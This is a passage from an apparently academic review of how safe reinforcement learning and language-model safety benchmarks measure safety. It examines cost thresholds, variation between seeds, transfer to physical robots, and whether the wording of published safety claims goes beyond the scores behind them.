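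| Method | Safety probability, threshold 0 | Safety probability, threshold 15 | Safe reward, threshold 0 | Safe reward, threshold 15 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C-TRPO | 88% | 66% | −2.2 | 1.2 |
| CPO | 86% | 69% | −1.3 | 0.3 |
| RCPO | 85% | 71% | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 79% | 82% | 0.1 | −0.2 |

The ranking of the four methods by safety probability reverses completely between the two thresholds. Five seeds are too few to distinguish methods that are adjacent in the ranking, but C-TRPO and TRPO-Lagrangian differ by more than the variation between seeds at both thresholds. Which of those two appears safer therefore depends on the threshold. C-TRPO also goes from the worst safe reward to the best.

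The case for SB-TRPO also depends on the threshold. On this task, its safety probability was 68 per cent and its safe reward was 1.6, far above RCPO's reward at a threshold of zero. At a threshold of 15, however, RCPO had a slightly higher safety probability and a reward of 1.0, a difference within the variation between seeds. SB-TRPO's advantage is more convincing on Push with the Point robot, where its safety probability was 79 per cent, against 58 to 64 per cent for the four methods at a threshold of 15. On the swimming robot's speed-limit task, raising the threshold to 15 cut CPO's safety probability from 99 per cent to 0.1 per cent.

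### When a positive threshold makes sense

Wagner and colleagues accept positive thresholds for costs such as wear or battery use. A robot that has to finish its job before its battery runs out can use energy freely up to that point, so the threshold has a physical meaning. The argument about a saturation point fits this battery limit much better than it fits a limit of 25 steps in an unspecified danger zone.

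Zero cost may also be unattainable. Tomilin and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which has limited sensors and cannot fully predict what pedestrians will do. They contrast it with the control of a nuclear reactor, which allows no margin for error. In Safety Gym's Button tasks, a moving obstacle could hit even a parked robot, so an agent could fail a zero-cost rule because of a collision it could not prevent.

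Cost cannot fall below zero, so with a threshold of zero a Lagrangian method's weight on cost can only rise. Wagner and colleagues point out that the outcome then depends heavily on the weight's initial value. A Lagrangian method's poor result at zero may therefore be stronger evidence about this mechanism than about whether the task can be done safely.

None of this is a reason to prefer a cost threshold of 25 to one of 15 or 35. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian with all three and found that its cost rose and fell with the threshold in every task. Lowering the threshold from 25 to 15 reduced return considerably more than raising it from 25 to 35 increased return. When there is no physical reason for a particular threshold, researchers could report results at several, which would at least show whether the ranking of algorithms stays the same.

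### General training settings change the return but not the cost

Tomilin and colleagues also varied the training settings of several methods one at a time, using three seeds for each value. Most of the settings, such as PPO's clipping range and the entropy coefficient, had nothing to do with safety. The clipping range limits how much an update can improve the training objective by making an action more or less likely. The entropy coefficient sets the size of a bonus that encourages exploration by rewarding varied actions. The table gives returns on the easiest Push task.

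| Setting | PPO-Lagrangian | PPO-PID | P3O | FOCOPS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No entropy bonus | 4.7 | 4.0 | 9.8 | 53.5 |
| Standard settings | 25.3 | 31.4 | 34.0 | 50.3 |
| Entropy coefficient raised from 0.005 to 0.02 | 70.1 | 69.7 | 74.5 | 29.3 |
| Clipping range cut from 0.3 to 0.1 | 81.2 | 81.4 | 82.1 | Not applicable |

With no entropy bonus, FOCOPS's return was at least five times that of any other algorithm, but with a large bonus it was less than half that of any other. Yet the average costs behind these returns were all between 24.2 and 26.4, except for one of 21.1. FOCOPS ranked first on this task in the main CRAX comparison, which used the standard clipping range of 0.3. With a range of 0.1, the other three algorithms all rank above it. Changing one of FOCOPS's own settings and training it for longer raised its return to 71.2.

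Three seeds is a small sample, but luck is unlikely to explain the effect of clipping, because three different methods improved by similar amounts and an intermediate value of 0.2 also helped all of them.

The costs barely moved because these methods regulate cost much as a thermostat regulates temperature. At the solution that a Lagrangian method is looking for, the weight $\lambda$ and the cost satisfy

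$$\lambda\,(J_c-d)=0 .$$

Either the weight is zero and the constraint makes no difference, or the cost equals the threshold. Whenever the constraint matters, the final cost therefore mainly reflects the researcher's choice of threshold. Tomilin and colleagues describe the safety of PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID and FOCOPS as robust to tuning, which is true if safety means meeting the constraint. But meeting the constraint doesn't make the agents equally cautious at every setting, since an agent that collects 81 points for a cost of 25 moves very differently from one that collects 25 points.

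Not every method regulates cost this well. P3O exceeded the limit on the Reach task, with a cost of 32.2 at its standard settings and 49.8 at another setting. PPO-Sauté, which shows the agent its remaining cost budget, was the most sensitive to its settings. On the easiest Goal task, it ignored the constraint at one value of its budget setting, with a return of 36.9 and a cost of 99.8. At another value, its cost fell to 0.2 but its return was −0.6. A safety score for PPO-Sauté therefore means little without the value of that setting.

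### Rankings under the threshold are rankings by return

Once several agents meet the threshold, researchers usually rank them by return. CRAX's count of wins works this way. If all the agents have costs of about 25, the cost score can't separate them, and the order depends entirely on how well they do the task. "The best safe method on Push" then means the method whose agent pushes the box best among those that met the threshold.

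Return at a fixed cost partly measures hazard avoidance, because an agent has to avoid hazards efficiently to earn a high return within a small cost limit. Unconstrained PPO earned less than 81 on the easiest Push task at about nine times the allowed cost, so any agent that earns 81 at a cost of 25 must be avoiding most of the hazards that PPO runs into. But hazard avoidance may not explain the gap between returns of 25 and 81 for the same method. With narrower clipping, the agent may have learned to steer around hazards more efficiently, or it may just have learned to push the box better.

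Tomilin and colleagues didn't include unconstrained PPO in their study of settings. Testing it with narrower clipping would help to decide between these explanations. If its return rose by a similar proportion, most of the gain would probably come from better pushing. If its return hardly changed, the setting would seem to help specifically with working under a constraint.

Agents with equal final costs can still differ in the harm they did while learning. Tomilin and colleagues measured this for four methods on the easiest level of each task, as the average amount by which cost exceeded the threshold over the whole of training, divided by the threshold:

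$$\text{CumViol}=\frac{1}{d\,(T_1-T_0)}\int_{T_0}^{T_1}\max\big(\hat C(t)-d,\,0\big)\,dt .$$

$\hat C(t)$ is the average episode cost after $t$ steps of training, which runs from $T_0$ to $T_1$. P3O had the highest value on every task where any method exceeded the limit, except Circle. On the humanoid's speed-limit task its value was above 1, meaning that its cost exceeded the limit by more than 25 per episode on average. P3O also has the most wins in CRAX. Exceeding the limit during training may not matter for a robot that learns in a simulator, but for one that learns in a warehouse, the ranking by final return would favour the method that broke the limit most.

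### Variation between seeds and between episodes

The seed determines the random choices made in training, such as the network's starting values and the actions the agent tries, so two runs with otherwise identical settings can produce very different agents. To find out how many runs a comparison needs, Tomilin and colleagues trained all their methods with 20 seeds on the easiest level of each task. They then calculated 95 per cent confidence intervals for the average final return and the average final cost.

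| Number of seeds | Half-width of the interval, as a share of the average |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | About 90% |
| 3 | 40% |
| 5 | 22% |

With three seeds, the number Ray and colleagues used for Safety Gym, an average return of 50 would typically have an interval from 30 to 70, which is wide enough to contain most of the differences that papers report. Some tasks also need more seeds than others. With ten seeds, the interval was about 5 per cent on Goal and Circle but still about 30 per cent on Push, Lift and Pathway, because some runs on the hardest tasks never produce a useful policy.

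A narrow interval isn't always reliable either. On Reach and Push, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to give similar results. The average return can also differ widely with the number of seeds. On the easiest Push task, FOCOPS averaged 52.8 over three seeds and 64.3 over ten, with the same standard settings.

Heger and others linked safety to steady results across the episodes of one trained agent, but the error bars in most results tables show only variation between seeds.

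Wagner and colleagues' results for TRPO-Lagrangian include an example of each. On the hopping robot's speed-limit task, the safety probability was 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.5 between seeds. Five seeds would give these figures if three agents never broke the limit and the other two broke it in every episode. On Goal with the Point robot, the average was 0.79 and the standard deviation was 0.06, so all five agents must have had violations in a fair share of their episodes. An engineer could test the hopping robots and discard the bad ones, but that wouldn't work for the Goal agents, even though their standard deviation is much smaller.

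## Tests in changed environments and on physical robots

A cost score describes how an agent behaved in one simulator. Anyone who reads it as a measure of hazard avoidance also expects the agent to behave similarly elsewhere. Researchers can check this by changing the hazards, their layout or the physics, or by running the agent on a physical robot.

If one agent with a low cost score has no accidents on a robot, that shows only that one method worked. To show that the score predicts accidents, researchers need to test several agents with different scores and find that those with lower scores have fewer accidents.

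### New layouts and harder levels

Safety Gym's navigation tasks rearrange the scene for every episode, so the cost score averages over layouts the agent has not seen before. A low score is therefore fair evidence that the agent will keep costs low in new layouts from the same generator, but much weaker evidence that it will do so in scenes the generator would never produce, such as a narrow corridor. The speed-limit tasks have no hazards to rearrange.

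Most of the difficulty levels in CRAX add hazards or tighten limits. The table shows how many of the eight tasks each constrained method finished under the cost threshold.

| Method | Easiest level | Middle level | Hardest level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO-PID | 8 | 4 | 7 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| PPO-Cost | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| CRPO | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| P3O | 5 | 6 | 6 |
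| PPO-Sauté | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The ranking of methods on the easiest level barely correlates with the ranking on the middle one (a rank correlation of .16), while the rankings on the middle and hardest levels agree well (.85). Some of the change in ranking is probably noise, since many of the unsafe results were only slightly over the threshold. Tomilin and colleagues trained new agents for each level, so these correlations compare methods and don't show how a trained agent would perform on a harder level.

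In another experiment, which they called "safety transfer", they trained unconstrained PPO on the hardest level of a task for half the allotted steps, then used the result as the starting point for a constrained method, which trained on the same level for the other half. Because the level stayed the same, this experiment doesn't test a changed environment either. On the Reach task, every method except FOCOPS ended up over the cost threshold. The procedure helped on Pathway, where agents trained from scratch had been too cautious and incurred less cost than allowed. It made no improvement on Goal. These results show that a method's score can depend on where training starts.

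Changing what the agent can see is more relevant. Safety-Gymnasium's robots detect hazards with a simulated lidar whose rays, unlike those of a real lidar, can pass through objects. Tomilin and colleagues retrained PPO and three constrained methods on camera images for the easiest levels of Goal, Push and Circle. The constrained methods earned less reward and no longer stayed reliably within the threshold. On the other five tasks, no method learned anything useful from images.

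### Changed mass and friction

Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025), in *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested trained agents under changed physics. They used three navigation tasks built with Safety-Gymnasium. Their agents earned a bonus for covering distance, so they had a reason to move, and had to keep their cost under a limit. During training, the experimenters mixed random noise into the actions of some agents:

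$$a=(1-\alpha)\,a_{\text{agent}}+\alpha\,a_{\text{random}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of noise. They then multiplied the robot's mass and its friction by eight values each, from 0.5 to 1.5, and measured the cost in all 64 combinations. The table gives the average over the combinations and the result for the worst one.

| Task | Cost limit | No noise: average, worst | $\alpha=0.23$: average, worst | $\alpha=0.29$: average, worst |
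| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One hazard | 5 | 317, 805 | 0.2, 2.3 | 0.1, 3.2 |
| Five hazards | 8 | 269, 863 | 21.5, 91 | 18.1, 96 |
| Eight hazards and eight vases | 25 | 89, 537 | 127, 286 | 168, 859 |

Most of the agents had learned safe behaviour under the original physics, so differences this large were hard to predict from their original scores. Training with noise solved the problem in the simplest task. In the other two tasks, none of the agents in the published results stayed within the limit on average, and in the hardest task, training with an $\alpha$ of 0.29 did worse than training without noise.

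Zubia and colleagues trained only one batch of agents and warn against using it to compare noise levels. But they regard the differences between individual agents as real, because they measured each agent's cost accurately. All the agents came from variants of one training method, so the study can't show whether a ranking of benchmark algorithms would stay the same after the change.

An agent with low cost under changed physics may be inactive. Zubia and colleagues wanted their agents to guide a second agent that had to reach a goal, and they point out that in many environments doing nothing is safe under any physics but useless for teaching another agent. Their one-hazard agent with an $\alpha$ of 0.29 was safe in all 64 combinations but was an exceptionally poor guide under the least favourable physics.

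Smaller changes can matter too. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on six simulated tasks whose physics changed between training and testing. In one, adapted from Safety Gym's PointGoal2, the test robot could be up to 5 per cent heavier than the training robot and have up to 40 per cent less damping in its joints. Agents trained in a single version of the simulator exceeded the cost limit across the six tasks, as did agents trained by domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's physical parameters during training so that the agent learns to cope with a range of them.

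As and colleagues also derived a bound that helps to explain such failures. Under certain smoothness assumptions,

$$C_{\text{real}}\;\le\;C_{\text{sim}}+\frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\,D .$$

$C_{\text{real}}$ and $C_{\text{sim}}$ are the expected costs in reality and in simulation, and $D$ is the average distance between where the robot ends up after one step in simulation and where it would end up in reality. $L$ measures how sharply future cost can change with the robot's state, and $\gamma$, a number slightly below 1, sets how much later costs count. With a $\gamma$ of 0.99, the fraction $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ is 99, so a small error per step can produce a large error in the total cost. SPiDR adds a penalty to the cost wherever copies of the simulator with different parameters predict different next states.

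### Physical robots

As and colleagues then tested policies trained in simulation on two physical robots. They ran each policy five times on a remote-controlled race car and ten times on a four-legged Unitree Go1. The car's cost depended on its kinetic energy when it hit an obstacle, with an added penalty for leaving the arena. The Go1's cost was the number of time steps in which a joint came close to the end of its range, where the legs can hit each other.

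Domain randomisation and SPiDR both met the cost limit in simulation, but domain randomisation badly exceeded it on both robots, while SPiDR still met it. Passing in simulation therefore did not show which method would fail on the hardware. There is some evidence, however, that simulated and real costs are related. When As and colleagues trained the car with a stricter limit in simulation, its real cost fell, although it stayed too high even with a simulated limit of zero.

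They also tried RAMU, an earlier method that had performed about as well as SPiDR on four simulated tasks. On the Go1, RAMU completed only 12 per cent of trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR never fell. The larger gap on the robot may not be due only to the move from simulation, because the simulated tasks were different and RAMU had trained without domain randomisation. The Go1's cost function also did not include falls.

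SPiDR's success depended partly on tuning its penalty weight. On the real robot, As and colleagues started with a high weight and lowered it until the measured cost came close to the limit. They report that the first, cautious setting was already safe.

In *Evaluation of Constrained Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Legged Locomotion*, Lee, Schroth and colleagues (2023) compared five constrained algorithms on a simulated walking robot whose joints had a speed limit. The best, a modified P3O, averaged 0.49 violations per episode, while most of the others averaged about 1 and unconstrained PPO averaged 533. Of the five, only the modified P3O was run on a physical robot, where it also broke the joint-speed limit less often than a PPO agent trained with penalties for violations. The ranking of the five algorithms therefore remains untested on a physical robot.

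Their robot also shows that a limit violation isn't the same as harm. They set the joint-speed limit at 6 radians per second, although the motors can reach about 8, so a violation didn't mean that anything had broken. The constrained robot's change in behaviour is better evidence of safety, because it slowed down before stepping off a 20-centimetre block, which softened the landing, while the PPO robot sped up.

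The Robot Air Hockey Challenge compared more methods. *A Retrospective on the Robot Air Hockey Challenge* (Liu, Günster and colleagues, 2024) describes 13 entries, including two baselines from the organisers, that controlled a simulated robot arm. Each entry received a success score and a separate total of penalty points: three for moving the mallet outside its permitted area, two for exceeding a joint's range, one for excessive joint speed, and up to two for slow computation. Across the 13 entries, the correlation between penalties and success was only −.17, so the penalty total wasn't just another measure of skill. An entry with no penalty points had the second-lowest success score.

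The organisers ran the top three tournament teams' agents on real arms, and all three played considerably worse than in simulation. Delays of about 40 milliseconds, absent from the simulator, could make a reasonable movement unsafe. Liu and colleagues still write that their modified simulator, which added noise and disturbances, closely predicts real results. The two recorded matches are weak evidence that it predicts safety. The organisers had tuned the agents by hand and added a safety layer to protect the equipment, so it is hard to know how many violations the agents would have committed without that layer.

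Other robot studies test only one method. For instance, in *Whole-Body Constrained Learning for Legged Locomotion via Hierarchical Optimization*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) walked a six-legged robot up snowy slopes and stairs. This shows that their controller can cope outdoors, but it doesn't rank methods against each other.

Five literature searches on safe transfer and robot deployment found no study that correlates benchmark cost with real harm across several algorithms. The searches did not specifically target such correlations, so such a study may exist. The predictive validity of cost scores therefore appears to be untested, which does not mean it is poor.

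### How road-safety researchers tested near misses

Road-safety researchers had a similar problem. Crashes at any one junction are rare, so engineers may wait years to find out whether a new layout is dangerous. Near misses are far more common. A standard way to define them is time to collision, the time until two road users would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. For a car following another,

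$$\text{TTC}=\frac{\text{gap between the cars}}{\text{speed of the rear car}-\text{speed of the front car}} .$$

A car that is 10 metres behind another and closing at 5 metres per second has a time to collision of 2 seconds. Researchers count an encounter as a conflict if this time falls below a threshold, often 1.5 seconds. The threshold is a human choice, like the boundary of a hazard circle, so researchers have to show that the number of conflicts is related to crashes.

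*Surrogate Safety Assessment Model and Validation* (Gettman, Pu and colleagues, 2008), a report for the US Federal Highway Administration, compared the number of conflicts in simulated traffic with the number of recorded crashes at 83 junctions with traffic lights in British Columbia. Junctions with more simulated conflicts tended to have more crashes, with a rank correlation of .46. The conflict counts accounted for about 41 per cent of the variation in crashes, but a simpler model that used only the amount of traffic accounted for 68 per cent. The simulation also produced too few conflicts between vehicles crossing each other's paths.

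The near-miss measure was moderately successful here. The comparison with traffic volume is the most useful part of the design, because busy junctions have more conflicts and more crashes, so the two could be correlated due to traffic alone. For robots, the amount of movement may have the same effect.

### An equivalent study for cost scores

A robotics laboratory could copy the design with trained agents in place of junctions, but it would need many agents. If the observed correlation between cost and collisions were .6, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from −.60 to .97 with five agents and from .44 to .72 with 80. The agents should come from several algorithms, each run with several seeds and cost thresholds, and some should be unconstrained, so that costs vary widely. Agents from the same algorithm tend to behave alike, so 80 of them would provide less information than 80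 unrelated agents.

The experimenters would first record each agent's simulated cost, then run the agent on hardware without further tuning. They would have to measure harm without using the cost function, for example with force sensors on padded obstacles or an observer who doesn't know which algorithm is in control. Otherwise a high correlation might show only that cost was defined the same way in the simulator and the laboratory. If the robot needs a safety layer, they could treat the layer's interventions as a separate outcome.

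Each agent would need many trials. An agent that collides in 1 per cent of episodes has a 90 per cent chance of completing ten trials without a collision, so the ten trials that As and colleagues ran on the Go1 would usually not reveal such collisions. Small, cheap robots that can survive a collision would make longer tests affordable, though the tests would be somewhat less realistic.

The analysis should then test whether simulated cost predicts collisions better than simpler measures, such as distance travelled and return. If distance travelled predicted collisions just as well, the cost score would add no information about hazard avoidance. Researchers would have direct evidence that cost measures hazard avoidance, at least for that robot and that kind of obstacle, if it still predicted collisions among agents that had travelled equally far and completed the same number of goals.

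## Reviews of benchmarks and the claims made from them

Nobody seems to have tested whether cost scores predict accidents, so whether a claim based on those scores is justified depends on how carefully it is worded. Language model researchers have examined this problem on a larger scale, reviewing hundreds of benchmarks and auditing a few in detail.

### Two systematic reviews

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts contained "benchmark" and either "LLM" or "language model". A language model screened these down to 522. Then 29 experts excluded another 77 and answered questions about each of the rest. Two reviewers independently answered the questions for 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged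 .52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the review's percentages are approximate.

About 78 per cent of the articles defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". About 53 per cent offered evidence of construct validity, though this could be as little as an argument that the design captured what users want. Only 35 per cent compared the benchmark with others that measure similar attributes, and 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

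Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* They searched conference papers and preprints for "benchmark" together with terms such as "safety", "fairness" or "adversarial", and coded the results in batches. They had stopped finding new patterns after 160 benchmarks, but continued to 210 to make sure. This method is better for discovering what kinds of weakness exist than for estimating how common they are, and Yu and colleagues describe their counts as indicative.

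They found that 170 of the benchmarks (81 per cent) test only risks specified in advance. Another 33 look for new examples of a risk that researchers already recognise, and only two revealed behaviour that nobody had anticipated. The main or only result of 166 benchmarks (79 per cent) is a pass rate or similar proportion. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels.

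### How far the reviews apply to control tasks

By a count of Yu and colleagues' table, only three of the 210 benchmarks are control tasks. LaMaSafe tests whether teams of agents obey constraints written in ordinary language, SafeBench tests simulated driving, and CARNOVEL tests how self-driving systems cope with unfamiliar scenes. MACHIAVELLI, in which agents collect rewards in text games, is arguably a fourth. Safety Gym, Safety-Gymnasium and AI Safety Gridworlds are not in the table. Bean and colleagues' search required a mention of language models, so it would have missed them too.

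The percentages therefore can't be transferred to safe reinforcement learning, but each criticism can be checked separately. The criticism of predefined risks applies to every CMDP benchmark, because someone has to write the cost function before any agent runs. The criticism of pass rates applies partly, because Safety Gym's cost is binary at each step but adds up to a count of unsafe steps. Much of that information is lost when a paper calls an agent safe because its mean cost is below 25.

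Two other criticisms by Yu and colleagues don't apply to Safety Gym. They found that 89 per cent of the benchmarks they reviewed use fixed data and 68 per cent test a single exchange with the model, but Safety Gym's layouts change every episode and its episodes last 1,000 steps.

One of their proposals is worth borrowing. They multiply a model's failure rate by how often the situation arises in use:

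$$\text{calibrated frequency}=(1-\text{refusal rate})\times\text{prevalence}.$$

Claude 3 Haiku, a model from 2024, refused 81 per cent of the benchmark's requests for sexual content and 85 per cent of those about violence or extremism. In a large collection of real conversations, sexual content was 7.5 times as common as violence or extremism. Although the refusal rates were similar, an estimated 1 in 90 queries would therefore lead to a harmful answer involving sexual content, compared with about 1 in 800 for violence or extremism.

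For a robot, the equivalent calculation is

$$\text{collisions per hour}=\text{collisions per encounter}\times\text{encounters per hour}.$$

A robot that hits 2 per cent of the obstacles it meets will average one collision an hour if it meets 50 obstacles an hour, and one every 50 hours if it meets one an hour. A cost score combines the robot's hit rate with how often it meets obstacles, which the benchmark's designers largely set by deciding how crowded to make the scene. Yu and colleagues also suggest treating a benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound on the risk in use. That seems wrong for Safety Gym, because its scenes may be far more cluttered than a real warehouse.

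### Safety scores that track capability

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues found that model rankings on many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with a general capability score. A developer could therefore raise a model's scores on these benchmarks just by making it more capable, and report the result as progress on safety.

Return is the closest thing to a capability score in safe reinforcement learning, and it can confound safety scores in either direction. Among the five algorithms that Ray and colleagues tested in Safety Gym, those with higher returns also had higher cost rates, so the least capable agents looked safest. Among the robot-navigation methods that He and colleagues tested, those that reached the goal most often had the lowest costs. A correction that assumes capable agents always look safer would increase the confounding in the Safety Gym results.

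Later work on language models suggests that the link between safety scores and capability is only part of the problem. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was meant to measure and checked whether those in the same group ranked the models similarly. For safety concepts, the correlations were often weak. This is a failure of convergent evidence, and it would remain even if safety scores were unrelated to capability.

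Desai and colleagues also found clear cases of the confounding Ren and colleagues described. The accuracy score on BBQ, a test of social bias, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. In some cases, benchmarks with the same answer format correlated more strongly than benchmarks for the same concept, which is the method effect Campbell and Fiske warned about. Desai and colleagues assigned the concepts themselves, and some are very broad, so a weak correlation might mean only that two benchmarks measure different parts of "bias".

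### An audit with a constant answer

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) audited four safety benchmarks for language-model agents, using up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. In one benchmark, R-Judge, a model reads 571 records of what an agent did and judges whether each was unsafe. The headline score is $F_1$, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right) and recall (the share of unsafe records the model identifies).

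Suppose a program answers "unsafe" every time. Its recall is 1 and its precision is $\pi$, the share of records that really are unsafe, so

$$F_1=\frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}=\frac{2\times0.527}{1.527}=0.690 .$$

Five of the 21 models with valid results scored less than this, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. The model o3-mini correctly recognised 97 per cent of the safe records and still scored only 0.702. Balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy on safe and unsafe records, correctly scores a constant answer at 0.5.

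This check is the same as adding a do-nothing robot to Safety Gym, and it took one line of arithmetic. Another of the four benchmarks, AgentHarm, is even closer to the idle-robot case because it scores how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails counts as safe. The small model Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm safety score (0.89) of 18 models, but recognised only 4 per cent of the safe records in R-Judge. The AgentHarm score alone doesn't show whether the model refused the tasks or tried and failed.

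Wang and colleagues then compared the safety scores with knowledge, as measured by two standard exams, MMLU and GPQA. On R-Judge, balanced accuracy had a correlation of .71 with MMLU, while the share of safe records recognised had a correlation of only .16. Whether a benchmark tracks capability may therefore depend on the scoring rule, even for one benchmark and one set of models.

They also asked whether safety scores were related to success at ordinary customer-service tasks once knowledge was taken into account. For three variables, the adjusted correlation is

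$$r_{xy\cdot z}=\frac{r_{xy}-r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}},$$

where $x$ is the safety score, $y$ is task success and $z$ is knowledge. (Wang and colleagues used a version based on ranks.) None of the three safety scores they could test had a clear remaining relation to success. This is weak discriminant evidence, as they acknowledge, because with about 20 models the study could reliably detect only correlations above roughly .62. The strongest adjusted relation, .72, was between AgentHarm and a test of whether models comply with harmful requests under jailbreak prompts. Both measure harmful compliance, so they call this convergent evidence and not evidence of general safety.

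Using the formula to adjust for how often each method reached the goal lowers the correlation between cost and collisions across He and colleagues' five navigation methods from .96 to about .81. With only five methods, an adjusted correlation below .95 is compatible with no relation. Adjusting for success is also questionable here because a collision ended the episode, so the adjustment removes part of what cost ought to predict.

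The audit shows that correlations between benchmarks can be misleading when few models are tested. With seven models, R-Judge and AgentHarm seemed to trade off against each other, with a correlation of −.64. With 18 models, the correlation was .02. When Wang and colleagues drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least .5, positive or negative. This is relevant to safe reinforcement learning, where most comparisons include fewer than ten methods.

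### An audit of whether one attribute explains the scores

Stewart and colleagues instead examined the pattern of individual answers in HELM Safety, a Stanford suite that combines five datasets into one score. Four of the five plausibly measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, but models passed between 92 and 94 per cent of the items on three of those, so only the fourth, HarmBench, still separated the 81 models.

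If a single tendency to refuse explains the answers, the probability that model $i$ passes item $j$ should follow something like

$$P(\text{pass})=\sigma\big(a_j(\theta_i-b_j)\big),$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's tendency to refuse, $b_j$ is the item's difficulty, $a_j$ is how sharply the item separates models, and $\sigma$ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the answers and tried to predict them from the rest. The best version with one tendency had a prediction error (log-loss) of 0.322. A version with three, for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text, had an error of 0.258 and did better in all five trials.

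The copyright items are the easiest to explain, since reproducing a text depends largely on having memorised it. Even without them, two tendencies predicted the answers slightly better than one, with errors of 0.278 and 0.293 respectively.

Stewart and colleagues also compared OpenAI's models with Anthropic's. Among models with similar overall refusal scores, 13 of the 398 items still showed a difference between the developers. When they matched models separately on each of the three types of request, only one item did. Matching on a single score that mixes several behaviours can therefore make two developers look different on particular items. They caution that the finer matching could also have hidden real differences.

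Researchers could run this analysis on Safety Gym, which already outputs a separate cost for each kind of object. If hazard avoidance is one attribute, agents that are good at avoiding vases should also be good at avoiding moving obstacles, after adjusting for difficulty. The main problem is the number of agents needed, since even 81 models is a small sample for this method. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, also recommends against combining different kinds of evidence into one safety score.

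### Seven claims and the scores behind them

Individual papers raise the same question of whether the wording about safety goes further than the score. The table covers seven papers from 2025 and 2026. This illustrative sample leans towards papers with unusually detailed results and can't show how common overstatement is.

| Paper | Wording about safety | Score behind it | Claim the score supports |
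| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Papadopoulos and Vouros | "Learning to maintain safety" (title) | Mean costs of 29 to 70 on four tasks where a human had 0 | Cost was lower than for an agent trained on reward alone, and so was reward |
| Tomilin and colleagues | The safety of three methods is robust to tuning | Mean cost under different training settings | The methods kept mean cost near the threshold under the settings tested |
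| Zubia and colleagues | "Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents" (title) | Mean cost under 64 combinations of mass and friction | Training with noise kept cost within the limit in the simplest of three tasks |
| As and colleagues | The first, cautious setting was already safe on the real robot | Cost over a few runs on hardware | Measured cost was within the limit in those runs |
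| He and colleagues | "Post-Training Reachability Verification" (title) | Share of states where an action stays within safety margins despite small sensor errors | The policy tolerates small sensor errors in that share of states |
| Pan and colleagues | Some agents stayed in "safe but unproductive regions" | Cost and success, reported separately | Some methods lowered cost partly by not finishing the task |
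| Tetteh and Fleming | An agent is tail-safe | Mean cost of the worst tenth of episodes | The worst tenth of the test episodes averaged no more than the threshold |

The first row has the widest gap. An agent with a mean cost of 70 hasn't maintained safety in any ordinary sense. Papadopoulos and Vouros could fairly reply that their agent never saw the cost signal, which makes the problem much harder, and that the title names a goal. But "Reducing constraint violations" would have described the result without hiding the difficulty.

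Judging papers by their titles is also harsh, because titles have to be short. Zubia and colleagues report their failures openly, and He and colleagues count collisions as well as check tolerance of sensor errors.

As and colleagues have the strongest evidence in the table for a claim about real machines, but even there the number of runs limits what "safe" can mean. If an event never happens in $n$ independent runs, the highest probability $p$ that is still compatible with the result, at the usual 95 per cent level, satisfies

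$$(1-p)^n=0.05 .$$

For ten runs, $p$ is about 26 per cent, so ten walks without a fall can't rule out a controller that falls in one walk out of four.

Tetteh and Fleming set a good example by defining their term numerically and stating the limitation in the title (*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*). Mestres and colleagues also carefully distinguish a limit on expected cumulative cost from a limit on the probability of collision, so a reader will not mistake the first for a guarantee about every episode.

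### Four recurring errors and their defences

The most common mistake is probably treating average compliance as a guarantee. A paper may report a mean cost below 25 and a few paragraphs later state that the agent "satisfies the safety constraint" or is simply "safe". One of Wagner and colleagues' agents would have passed the usual threshold while violating the constraint in 32 per cent of episodes. Even specialists who read "safe" as a technical term for meeting the constraint can't tell from the word alone whether that constraint applies to the average, to every episode or to every step, since all three kinds are common. The phrase "mean cost below 25" is short and avoids this ambiguity.

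Another error is to treat a higher return as greater safety. Researchers make it most easily when they name the compliant method with the highest return as the winner, as Tomilin and colleagues did. Better task skills can also raise the return, so a higher return at the same cost does not necessarily mean that a method avoids hazards more efficiently. Authors who infer safety from return should show that harm dominates the reward, as crashes did in the helicopter contest.

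Researchers also interpret stability as hazard avoidance. Gehring and Precup did so when they called predictable squares safer. Readers could easily interpret a high score for tolerating sensor errors the same way today, but TD3 had such a score and collided often. Unsteadiness may well precede failure in some systems, such as a hovering helicopter, but people who defend stability measures on that basis need to show that it does so in the task being tested.

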